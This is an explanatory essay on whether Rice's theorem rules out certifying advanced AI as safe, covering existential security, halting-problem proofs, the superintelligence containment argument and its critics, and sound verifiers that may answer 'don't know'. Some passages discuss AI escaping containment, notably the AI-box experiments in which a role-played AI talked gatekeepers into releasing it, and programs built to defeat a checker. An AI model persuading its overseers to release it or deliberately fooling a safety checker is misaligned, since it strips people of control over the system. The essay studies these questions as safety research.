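# Rice's theorem and whether a civilization can certify its own software safe

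## Why would a theorem about programs bear on a civilization's survival?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Henry Gordon Rice published it in 1953. Roughly, he proved that no single algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. One consequence is that nobody can write a bug finder that works perfectly on every program, though programmers have worked within this limit for seventy years without much trouble.

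Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if no general method can tell safe programs from unsafe ones, a civilization that relies on powerful AI systems can never remove the danger they pose, and that given enough time this danger will destroy it. Other researchers think Rice's theorem has little bearing on a civilization's survival, because a civilization can choose which programs it runs. The dispute draws on the philosophy of humanity's long-run survival and the checking of computer programs, which are seldom discussed together, and it is hard to follow without a few terms from each.

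### Existential security

This report takes most of its terms about survival from Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. A global collapse of civilization would also count if humanity could never recover, as would a dystopia it could never escape.

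Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it a few times, as when they raise the dykes after a flood. This fails with existential risks because nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson. Ord therefore asks for institutions that keep humanity from falling victim even once across its entire future. Even one existential catastrophe in ten million years would fail this unusually strict standard, although an airline with one crash in ten million flights has an excellent record.

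Existential security is Ord's term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. EA Forum's *Existential security*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, describes the risk in this state as negligible. According to the entry, existential security is the first of three stages in Ord's larger scheme: humanity reaches safety, then reflects at length on what it wants, and only then sets about achieving it. To reach safety, humanity has to get through the dangers of the next few decades and set up safeguards that will keep working for the long run. The argument from Rice's theorem concerns the second task.

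For Ord, existential security requires humanity to bring this century's existential risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that the total risk over the whole future stays small. It does not require zero risk, which he regards as impossible. A constant risk could also be compatible with security if it were extremely low. A moderate risk that persists is not, because the chances of disaster compound from one century to the next. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord estimates this century's risk at about one in six and says humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at that level.

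AI accounts for a large part of that estimate. In the same interview, he gives about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if that happens, an 80% chance that humanity stays in charge of its future through the transition. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives about a 10% chance of losing control permanently. He worries because humans direct what happens on Earth through their mental abilities, and if machines surpass those abilities, it is unclear why humans would remain in control.

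The argument from Rice's theorem requires a civilization to depend on its software for more than this one transition. Suppose a civilization hands its power grids, weapons and scientific research to AI systems. Its safety then depends on how those systems behave for as long as they run. A good first year is little assurance of this, because a program can work correctly for a decade and then fail on an input that nobody tried. By then, its owners may also have replaced half of its code.

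Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that the world already runs billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee that they are safe. Nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone will not set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes, but people open applications anyway, and no such disaster has happened. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best human minds, and they note that machine learning already makes software's behaviour harder to anticipate. Whether a guarantee could replace this confidence depends on whether programs can be checked for safety.

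### The vocabulary of verification

A program is a finite list of instructions that turns inputs into outputs or actions. Suppose a hospital pump runs the following program, which takes a patient's weight in kilograms and returns a drug dose in milligrams.

```
def dose(weight):
    amount = 2 * weight
    if amount > 100:
        amount = 100
    return amount
```

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Here it might be that the dose is at most 100 milligrams for every weight. An engineer who tries the weights 10, 60 and 90 will see doses of 20, 100 and 100, which is encouraging, but a proof covers every weight instead of just three. If twice the weight is more than 100, the program resets the dose to 100. Otherwise, the dose is already within the limit. These are the only possible cases, so the program meets its specification. Formal verification is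 this kind of reasoning carried out in full mathematical detail, with a machine checking each step.

The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If a nurse types a negative weight, the program returns a negative dose and still meets the specification, though whoever wrote the specification presumably did not intend that. A specification of "safe" would be far harder to write for an AI system acting in the world. Alfonseca and colleagues set that difficulty aside by supposing that somebody has expressed a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language, and they argue that the checking would still fail.

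The pump's limit is a semantic property, which means that it depends only on what the program does. If a programmer replaced the four lines inside the function with a single line that returns the smaller of 100 and twice the weight, the program would behave identically and still respect the limit. Having fewer than ten lines, by contrast, is a property of the program's text, and anyone can check it by counting. The limit is also non-trivial, since some programs respect it and others don't. For example, deleting the two middle lines that cap the amount produces a program that doesn't.

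A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and reports whether the program meets the specification. It is sound if it never certifies a program that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every program that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound and one that certifies every program is complete. Neither is useful to the hospital, which wants a sound verifier that also certifies the programs the hospital needs.

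A property is decidable if one algorithm can take any program, always halt, and correctly answer whether the program has that property. For the dose limit, the algorithm would have to handle even programs with millions of lines and programs written to confuse it. Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm, so the property is undecidable. This means that no single method gives the right answer for every possible program. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program stays within its limit, as the three-sentence argument did for the five-line program above.

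### The argument from undecidability

With these terms in place, the argument against existential security has five steps.

1. Safety is a non-trivial semantic property. Whether a program harms people depends on what it does, and some programs do harm while others do not.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides such a property for all programs.
3. So every checking procedure leaves some chance that a civilization will run an unsafe system.
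4. A civilization keeps writing and changing software without end, and so it takes this chance again and again.
5. So catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the long run, and existential security is impossible.

The first two steps concern programs in general. The third introduces chance and a civilization that has to act on the results of its checks. Different authors have supplied different parts of the argument, and several of them would not accept all of it.

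The first steps have the most published support. Alfonseca and colleagues list "harm humans" among the non-trivial properties to which Rice's theorem applies. They separately prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the corresponding claim about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend. They treat alignment as a condition on the outputs a model gives for its inputs, and conclude that no procedure can decide for every model whether it meets that condition.

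The usual reasoning for the third step is that a checker that cannot be perfect must sometimes be wrong. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must at best accept an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but not zero. In a wider survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort the known impossibility theorems that apply to AI into five groups by mechanism. They similarly conclude that the theorems based on deduction rule out any 100% guarantee of security.

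The closest formal counterpart to the fourth step is a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. AGI usually means a system that can handle roughly any intellectual task a human can, and many people expect such systems to rewrite their own code. The preprint represents self-modification as an operation that turns one program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita argues that even if the present version has been certified safe, no algorithm can determine from that certificate, for systems in general, whether the next version will be safe too. On this account, only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified permanently, and these no longer count as general. A civilization that wanted the benefits of self-improving AI would have to keep renewing its certificates forever, with no general method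 for doing so.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the survey's second author, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that the best humanity can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not enough where existential risk is concerned. Speaking to Info-Tech Research Group, he compared hoping to control superintelligence to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. He said people are asking for a "perpetual safety machine" and put the chances of getting one close to zero.

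Forrest Landry, a philosopher and writer, goes further. In the conversation recorded in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he introduces Rice's theorem with the example of a message from an alien civilization. The people who receive it want to know whether it is safe to read, but no general method can determine this. His case does not rest on Rice's theorem alone. He names several other things that a guarantee of safety would need, such as complete knowledge of a system's inputs and a way of constraining what it does, and argues that each is also unattainable, in some cases for reasons of physics. In his view, developing general AI ends in the permanent loss of all life on the planet. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of his work, states the same conclusion without qualification and applies it to any attempt to use AGI.

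One can also accept that some risk is permanent without predicting doom. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from Rice's theorem and some related results that general-purpose AI carries inevitable residual risks. It recommends that institutions plan for them with layered defences and formally verifiable subsystems.

Most critics of the argument don't dispute its first two steps but deny that the third follows. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, makes this objection. It argues that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular programs, which they have usually written so that somebody can understand them. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras'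 theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

On this view, a builder can get around the theorem in at least two ways. The first is to restrict the design. Melo and colleagues, who accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, propose building it into the architecture from the start and requiring that the system always halt after finitely many steps. The second is to limit the time allowed for checking. The builder could give the verifier a day, for example, and refuse to run any program it has not certified by then. A sound verifier used this way will reject some safe programs, which the builder can rewrite in a form that is easier to check. CSER does not conclude that advanced AI will be easy to predict. It considers the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk, but attributes that risk to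 the difficulty of the engineering, not to Rice's theorem.

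## What does Rice's theorem say, and why is it true?

Rice proved his theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University, supervised by Paul Rosenbloom. The published paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), states the theorem for the sets of numbers that programs can output. Textbooks usually state it for the functions that programs compute, and the same reasoning proves both versions.

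### The exact statement

The pump program in the previous section returns a dose for every weight. A program with a faulty loop might return a dose for a weight of 60 but run forever on 61. Such a program computes a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. A partial function is computable if some program computes it. Because programs are finite texts, we can number them all and write φₓ for the partial function that program x computes. Many different programs compute the same function.

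Let P be any set of partial computable functions. Rice's theorem is that if P is neither empty nor the set of all partial computable functions, then no algorithm can take an arbitrary number x, always halt, and correctly determine whether φₓ belongs to P.

For the pump, P contains the functions that never take a value above 100. The property is semantic because two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial because P contains some computable functions but not all of them. A program's running time is not part of the function it computes, so the theorem does not cover questions about speed.

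### The halting problem

The usual proof starts from an older result about the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(p, i)` that always returned the correct answer for program p and input i. A programmer could then write this:

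```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p and uses `halts` to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If p halts, `contrary` goes into an endless loop, and if p runs forever, `contrary` stops. Now the programmer runs `contrary` on its own text. If it halts, `halts` must have returned "yes", which sends `contrary` into the loop, so it doesn't halt. If it runs forever, `halts` must have returned "no", which makes `contrary` stop. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can write `halts`.

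### From halting to harm

Suppose now that the hospital owns a perfect checker, which can read any program and correctly report whether it ever returns a dose above 100 milligrams. Take any program T and any input i, and write a new pump program around them:

```
def dose(weight):
    simulate(T, i)
    return 500
```

The first line inside the function runs T on i and discards T's output, so nothing T does can count as a dose. If T halts on i, the program reaches the last line and gives every patient 500 milligrams. If T runs forever, the program never returns anything, so it never breaks the limit. The program is therefore unsafe exactly when T halts on i.

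The hospital would never have to run this program. It could write it, give it to the checker, and tell from the verdict whether T halts on i. Since T and i were arbitrary, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues use a program with this structure in their separate proof about harm to humans.

The argument about doses works for any non-trivial set P of functions. We can assume that the function that is undefined on every input lies outside P. If it lies inside, we apply the argument to the functions outside P instead, since deciding one set also decides the other. Because P is not empty, some program b computes a function in P. We build a program that first simulates T on i and then runs b on its own input. If T halts on i, the new program computes the same function as b, which is in P. Otherwise it computes the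 function that is undefined on every input, which is not in P. An algorithm that decided membership in P would again solve the halting problem.

Rice proved that the difficulty remains even if the hospital accepts only programs that always return an answer. The following program shows why, assuming weights are whole numbers.

```
def dose(weight):
    if halts_within(T, i, weight):
        return 500
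    return 0
```

Here `halts_within` simulates T on i for at most as many steps as the patient's weight in kilograms, and reports whether T has stopped by then. The program always finishes. Because the theorem puts no upper limit on weight, the program gives an overdose for some weight exactly when T eventually halts on i, so deciding whether it is safe is as hard as before. Melo and colleagues want AI systems that always halt, but this requirement alone does not make safety decidable. Rice added that an even tighter restriction, to the primitive recursive functions, does not help either. Roughly, these are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start.

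### Why unsafe programs are easier to find

The hospital could build a checker that only had to confirm when a program is unsafe. It could simulate a pump program for one step on a weight of 1, then for two steps each on weights of 1 and 2, then for three steps each on 1, 2 and 3, and so on. If the program returns more than 100 milligrams for any weight, the search will eventually give that weight enough steps to find the overdose. By applying the search to all programs in rotation, the hospital could produce an endless list on which every unsafe program eventually appears.

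No procedure can produce the corresponding list of safe programs. If one existed, the hospital could generate both lists at once and wait for a given program to appear on one of them. Since every program is either safe or unsafe, the hospital would always get the correct answer eventually, and Rice's theorem rules that out. In practice, a program that has passed a million simulated trials may still be unsafe, and no number of further trials can prove it safe if the range of inputs is unlimited.

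This asymmetry depends on being able to recognise a forbidden output when it appears. Some violations never show up at any particular moment. Suppose the pump must eventually return some dose for every weight. A program violates this by running forever on some input, and however long an observer waits, it could still be a slow program. No algorithm can list all the programs that meet this specification, or all those that violate it. An AI system could cause a similar problem if people could not tell which of its outputs were harmful.

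By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and Norman Shapiro, if some procedure can list all the programs whose functions belong to P, then a function belongs to P exactly when some finite part of it does. Unsafe functions meet this condition, because a dose of 500 milligrams for a single weight makes a function unsafe whatever else it does. Safe programs, however, cannot all be listed. The function with no values is safe and is a finite part of every function, so if safe programs could be listed, every function would have to be safe.

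Rice had conjectured a version of this in his 1953 paper. He imagined preparing a series of finite sets, which he called key sets, then setting all programs running and listing each program as soon as its outputs included every member of a key set. For the pump, with doses in whole milligrams, the key sets would be {101}, {102}, {103} and so on. He suspected that no procedure for listing programs by their behaviour could be more general than this.

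Rice's own proof of the main theorem uses a related idea instead of the reduction above. He showed that if the programs for a non-trivial class of output sets can be listed, the class must contain the set of all non-negative integers. A decision procedure for such a class would let us list the programs for both the class and its complement, so both would have to contain that set, which is impossible.

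### Every sound verifier misses a safe program

Since safe programs cannot all be listed, a sound verifier must fail to certify some of them. One can say more than this, because there is a recipe that turns any sound verifier V into a safe program that V misses:

```
def dose(weight):
    if V(own_text) == "certified":
        return 500
    return 0
```

Here `own_text` stands for the complete text of the program itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a programmer can write programs that obtain their own text, so this isn't circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* covers the theorem.

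If V certifies the program, then the program returns 500 milligrams and is unsafe, which contradicts the assumption that V is sound. So V does not certify it. The program then either returns 0 for every weight or, if V never reaches a verdict, runs forever without returning anything. It is safe in both cases.

Logicians call a set productive if a mechanical recipe can take any procedure that lists only members of the set and produce a member that the procedure misses. The set of safe programs is productive. The unsafe programs therefore form a creative set, which is a set that can be listed but whose complement is productive. Post introduced this notion in 1944 in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*.

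An engineer could patch V by adding the missed program to an approved list. The patched verifier would still be sound, but the recipe would then produce a new program that it misses. The same would happen after every later upgrade, so no upgrade can make a sound verifier complete.

It is less clear how much this should worry the hospital. Nobody has a use for a pump program that consults a verifier about itself and otherwise returns 0. If V always reaches a verdict, that program also computes the same function as one that just returns 0, which any reasonable verifier would certify. V therefore fails to certify one version of a program but can certify another that behaves the same way. The proof does not show how many useful programs a good verifier would reject. A sound verifier also lets no unsafe program through, which matters for the third step of the argument from undecidability, the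 claim that every checking procedure leaves some chance of running an unsafe system.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice concluded from his theorem that no general method can extract any information at all about a program's set of outputs from the program. He immediately noted the main limitation of this result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The short proof about the capped pump program was such a method.

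Questions about a program's text, such as how long it is, also remain decidable, and so do questions about a fixed number of steps. We can find out whether a program halts on an input within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. We can even check whether it does so on every input, because a program that reads one symbol per step can read at most a thousand symbols, which leaves only finitely many cases. Finally, the theorem allows verifiers that sometimes answer "don't know".

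The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is a good test of how far such methods can go. It concerns Turing machines, very simple idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. The number of states is roughly the number of rows in this table, and it measures the program's size. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that halts when started on a blank tape. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, it would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, since any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever.

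Even so, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870. They reduced the about 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones, then determined whether each remaining machine halts. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this value.

They did it with a collection of partial methods, most of which share one idea. Suppose a set of tape configurations includes the starting one, no step of the machine leads out of the set, and no configuration in the set is a halting one. Then the machine never halts. A program can search for such a set and, if it gives up without finding one, try another method. Each method is sound but incomplete. The same reasoning can prove a program safe, with "halting" replaced by "returning an overdose".

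The automatic methods left 13 machines undecided, and the collaboration had to find a separate proof for each. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a permanent loop, so testing it by simulation would have been useless. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The collaboration settled every machine in this large finite collection despite undecidability, but nothing guaranteed in advance that the available methods would suffice. Blanchard and colleagues already know of some six-state machines whose halting they consider a hard mathematical problem.

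### Undecidable is not the same as unprovable

Undecidability, in the sense of Rice's theorem, applies to the question of safety across all programs, not to the safety of a single program. For any single program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which.

A single program can still be very hard to judge. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state Turing machine tests the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds a counterexample. If halting triggered an overdose, proving this machine safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians may do that one day, but for now nobody knows whether the machine is safe.

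Unprovability is a stronger obstacle, and it is relative to a particular set of axioms. It also follows from the productive-set argument. Let V be a procedure that searches through all proofs from some fixed axioms and certifies a program when it finds a proof that the program is safe. If the axioms never prove an unsafe program safe, then V is sound, so it misses some safe program. The axioms therefore cannot prove that program safe.

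A more natural example comes from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF), which are enough to derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A pump program could go through every possible proof in ZF, one after another, and return 500 milligrams if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is free of contradictions, as almost all mathematicians believe, the search never ends and the program is safe. But proving the program safe would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, cannot be done in ZF unless ZF is inconsistent.

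Such a program can be small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Yedidia and Aaronson described a machine with 7,910 states that runs forever, although standard set theory cannot prove that it does. Their construction relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The same month, Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 with a machine that searches directly for a contradiction. Progress was then slow until October 2026, when four new records came within ten days. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record as of 21 October 2026 is a 215-state machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov, who formalised the result in Rocq (formerly Coq) with help from the AI model Claude.

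The true minimum may be far lower. It is at least six, since methods that ZF can reproduce have settled all the five-state machines. Scott Aaronson had earlier conjectured that ZF already fails to determine the Busy Beaver value for 20 states. After new results on six-state machines, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025) that perhaps he should now conjecture that the failure begins at seven, eight or nine states. This is a guess, but if it is right, keeping programs short would not be enough to keep their behaviour provable.

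Mathematicians can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever if they adopt stronger axioms that imply the consistency of ZF. But then there is another program that runs forever and can't be proved to do so from the stronger axioms. For one such system, which adds an axiom about extremely large infinite sets, BusyBeaverWiki lists a machine with 493 states.

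## Does it follow that no advanced AI can be shown to be safe?

Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once, but a civilization deciding whether to switch on an AI system needs to judge only one. Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that a superintelligence would be so general that judging it would amount to judging every program, so nobody could contain one with certainty. The paper got a lot of press attention, and CSER wrote its reply partly because many popular summaries presented the paper as ruling out any complex AI system free of unintended consequences.

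### The containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R, which takes a description D of the state of the world as input and acts on the world according to its output. Two functions are needed to contain the machine. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is "true" and allows it if the result is "false". Since the check itself must not hurt anybody, Harm has to predict the consequences by simulating R in isolation from the outside world.

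The proof that nobody can write Harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for T.

```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    simulate(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

The simulation is harmless because T has no connection to the outside world. The last line stands for any explicit routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I. A perfect checker would solve the halting problem, as with the pump program that returned 500 milligrams after a simulation. Harm therefore cannot exist, which is their Theorem 1.

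Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs, so they need a further premise to apply it to a superintelligence. Their Assumption 2 is that R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can run any program when given that program's text. They also assume that D includes every input such a machine could run, and that R's programming language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem.

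They conclude from this that formal verification will not help, because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, and such restrictions "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation. They also conclude that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must accept an error rate above zero.

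### One program and all its inputs

CSER replies that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the argument, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program whose text stays fixed while its inputs, T and I, vary. Even for a single fixed program, it can be undecidable which inputs lead to harm. A superintelligence would also be one program facing an enormous variety of inputs, which is why Assumption 2 looks like a plausible way to extend the result to it.

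A builder, however, mainly wants to know whether a program is safe on every input it might receive. This is easy to answer for HaltHarm, which harms people when given a Turing machine that halts immediately. It is therefore unsafe, and the builder should not run it. Sorting HaltHarm's inputs into harmful and harmless ones is undecidable, but the builder needs to do that only if they insist on running HaltHarm on every harmless input. Control does require this sorting, since it must allow every harmless run (completeness) and block every harmful one (soundness).

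CSER also rejects Assumption 2. Engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and it could still surpass humans at every task they routinely face, because those tasks are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that people could carry out any program by hand, but they choose what to do for reasons, and we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle.

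Engineers could build AI systems with such limits, but this offers less reassurance about the systems they are building now. Pérez-Acle (2026) notes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that language models with access to tools already submit code for execution. An agent that can write and run code in an ordinary programming language can run any program, much as Assumption 2 requires. A safety case that works only if builders give up this ability would not cover many of the systems people want.

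Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to the Busy Beaver problem. When they wrote, about 40 five-state Turing machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. They reasoned that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, must be harder to judge. Mathematicians have since determined whether each five-state machine halts. The comparison was doubtful anyway, because a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. A million-line program that engineers wrote to be understood may be easier to reason about than a tiny machine found by exhaustive search.

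### An interpreter that provably stays in its own memory

Suppose that Assumption 2 is true and an advanced AI must be able to run any program. We can test whether this puts its safety beyond proof by looking at the simplest system of this kind, an interpreter. An interpreter takes the text of another program and carries out its instructions. This one runs any Turing machine:

```
def interpret(rules, tape):
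    state, position = "start", 0
    while state != "halt":
        symbol = tape.get(position, "blank")
        state, tape[position], move = rules[state, symbol]
        position = position + move
    return tape
```

Here `rules` is a table describing the machine to run, and `tape` records the symbol in each square. On each pass through the loop, the interpreter reads the symbol at its current position, finds the matching rule and follows it. Because a user can supply any table, the interpreter is universal. No algorithm can determine, for every table and tape, whether the interpreter will ever stop.

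We can still prove that the interpreter never changes anything outside its own memory, which consists of the tape and the four variables `state`, `position`, `symbol` and `move`. It has changed nothing else before the first pass, and each pass changes only the variables and one square of the tape. So however many passes it makes, it never sends a message or alters a file. If the table lacks a rule that the interpreter needs, the interpreter stops with an error, which does no damage outside its memory either.

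The proof covers every program the interpreter could run, whether or not the program halts, without examining any of them. It assumes that the programming language and the hardware work correctly, and that the computer always has room for a longer tape.

Pérez-Acle uses the same idea in one of his lemmas. An interpreted program's outward actions are only instructions in a text, so the interpreter can check each one and either perform it or skip it. For example, if a program contains an order to open a safe, the interpreter can skip it and continue with the next one.

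The proof of Theorem 1 relies on an interpreter like this. HaltHarm simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, and the argument works only because the simulation hurts nobody. Alfonseca and colleagues also require Harm to simulate, without consequences, a program that might kill people. In both places they assume that somebody can run any program safely.

This reveals a gap between Assumption 2 and their conclusion. Even if a system can simulate every program and its language includes a harmful operation, the simulated programs may never trigger that operation. To show that containment fails for a particular system, they would also have to assume that the system carries out in the world whatever actions its simulated programs specify.

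### What becomes hard to prove

We could prove that the interpreter stays in its memory because this is true whatever program it runs. Other properties, such as whether the interpreter eventually stops or whether it leaves the number 500 on the finished tape, depend on the program's table. No algorithm can settle such questions for every table, because it would then decide a non-trivial semantic property of all Turing machines, which Rice's theorem rules out.

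Suppose the hospital connects the interpreter to its drug pump and reads each dose off the finished tape. No algorithm can pick out exactly those tables that never order more than 100 milligrams. But the hospital can add a line of code after the interpreter that reduces any larger dose to 100. The limit then holds for every table, and the proof is about as short as it was for the original pump program. A timer that stops the interpreter after a minute and calls a nurse would deal with programs that never finish. Neither addition ensures that the dose is right for the patient. That depends on the interpreted program, so somebody would have to verify it too.

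An AI system whose only output is text raises the same problem in a more serious form. A proof that it stays within its memory doesn't limit what its text can persuade people to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran five experiments in which he played an AI and tried, only by chat, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He succeeded in three, according to Fox (2024) in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Builders could prevent this by giving the system no output, but then it would be useless, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out. Builders can therefore prove something worthwhile about a very general system, but much of the danger lies in the output they deliberately allow.

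### Traits that depend on how a program works

Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, raises a different objection. He accepts Rice's theorem but doubts that it applies to what people want from AI. Fox calls any set of programs a "trait," and he calls a trait "syntactic" if it is not a semantic property. Rice's theorem does not apply to syntactic traits, and some of them, such as having exactly 50 states, are easy to check.

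Fox argues that the traits people care about are probably syntactic, because they depend partly on how a program arrives at its output. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question and doubts that people would think it equally intelligent. He also imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff and two kinds of collision. A program that almost always deliberates too long in such cases could not count as moral. Adding pointless loops can slow a program down without changing the function it computes, so Fox can prove that a non-trivial trait with a time limit is never semantic.

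Fox treats containment similarly. A program that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does its normal work computes the same function as one that never wrote the secret, but somebody watching the tape could read it. He therefore requires a contained machine to avoid leaks during the computation as well as in its output, which makes containment a syntactic property.

Whether Rice's theorem applies thus depends on the definition. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if it concerns only the machine's output, as it does for Alfonseca and colleagues. A longer list of requirements is also undecidable if every item is semantic and the combination is non-trivial. Adding a few exceptions does not change this. Fox proves that a trait with a non-empty semantic part remains undecidable if only finitely many other programs have it, since an algorithm could handle those from a list. *The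 Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines properties of agents purely by their interactive behaviour and concludes that every non-trivial one is undecidable. This is compatible with Fox's results, because the definition excludes syntactic traits.

Fox's objection is weaker than it might seem, because a syntactic trait can also be undecidable. One example is the trait of both respecting the pump's dose limit and having an even number of lines. This trait is syntactic because adding a blank line removes it without changing what the program does. But anyone who could decide whether a program has this trait could also decide whether it respects the dose limit, by first adding a blank line if the program has an odd number of lines.

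Time limits don't necessarily help either. The earlier pump program, which simulates T for as many steps as the patient's weight in kilograms, always produces an answer, and its running time grows with the weight. If the time limit allows such programs, deciding which programs are both fast enough and safe is still as hard as the halting problem. Fox expects containment to be undecidable even on his definition, and he presents his claims about intelligence and morality as conjectures. His results show that Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle the question, but they don't provide a method for settling it.

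Fox's conclusion is closer to CSER's. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he notes that people choose what goes into the programs they build, so they don't have to control a machine that arrives as a black box. He worries that they are giving up this advantage, since many modern deep learning models are black boxes even to their makers. Having to verify only one particular program, rather than all programs, is little help to a builder who doesn't understand that program.

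### Why a verifier need not make errors

The claim that an error rate always remains has spread beyond the original paper. Haider repeats it in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and recommends that safety work accept a small but non-zero error rate. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, says Rice's theorem implies that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour can never be total.

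A checker that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" for every program in finite time will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of corrections would turn it into the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out.

A verifier that may also answer "don't know" can avoid wrong answers by answering "safe" only when it has found a proof, "unsafe" only when it has found a run that breaks the specification, and "don't know" when its time is up. Because safety is undecidable, it will answer "don't know" for infinitely many programs. If the hospital runs only the programs that the verifier labels "safe", its patients are protected from the others, including those that nobody can classify.

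Programmers already use verifiers of this kind for the halting problem itself. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gives the example of Coq, whose type checker accepts only programs that are sure to halt. It also rejects some programs that would have halted, which programmers then have to rewrite.

The phrase "error rate" is also misleading because a rate depends on how often the difficult programs turn up, and undecidability implies only that they exist. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the checker, while typical ones cause little trouble. We may learn little about advanced AI from random programs, because it might well design programs to defeat a checker. But even a brilliant adversary cannot get a sound verifier to certify an unsafe program, and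 can at most make it answer "don't know".

The drawback is that a builder may have to do without useful programs. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, no such list exists. But a hospital that needs only a dozen pump programs, and has a proof for each, can write the list by hand.

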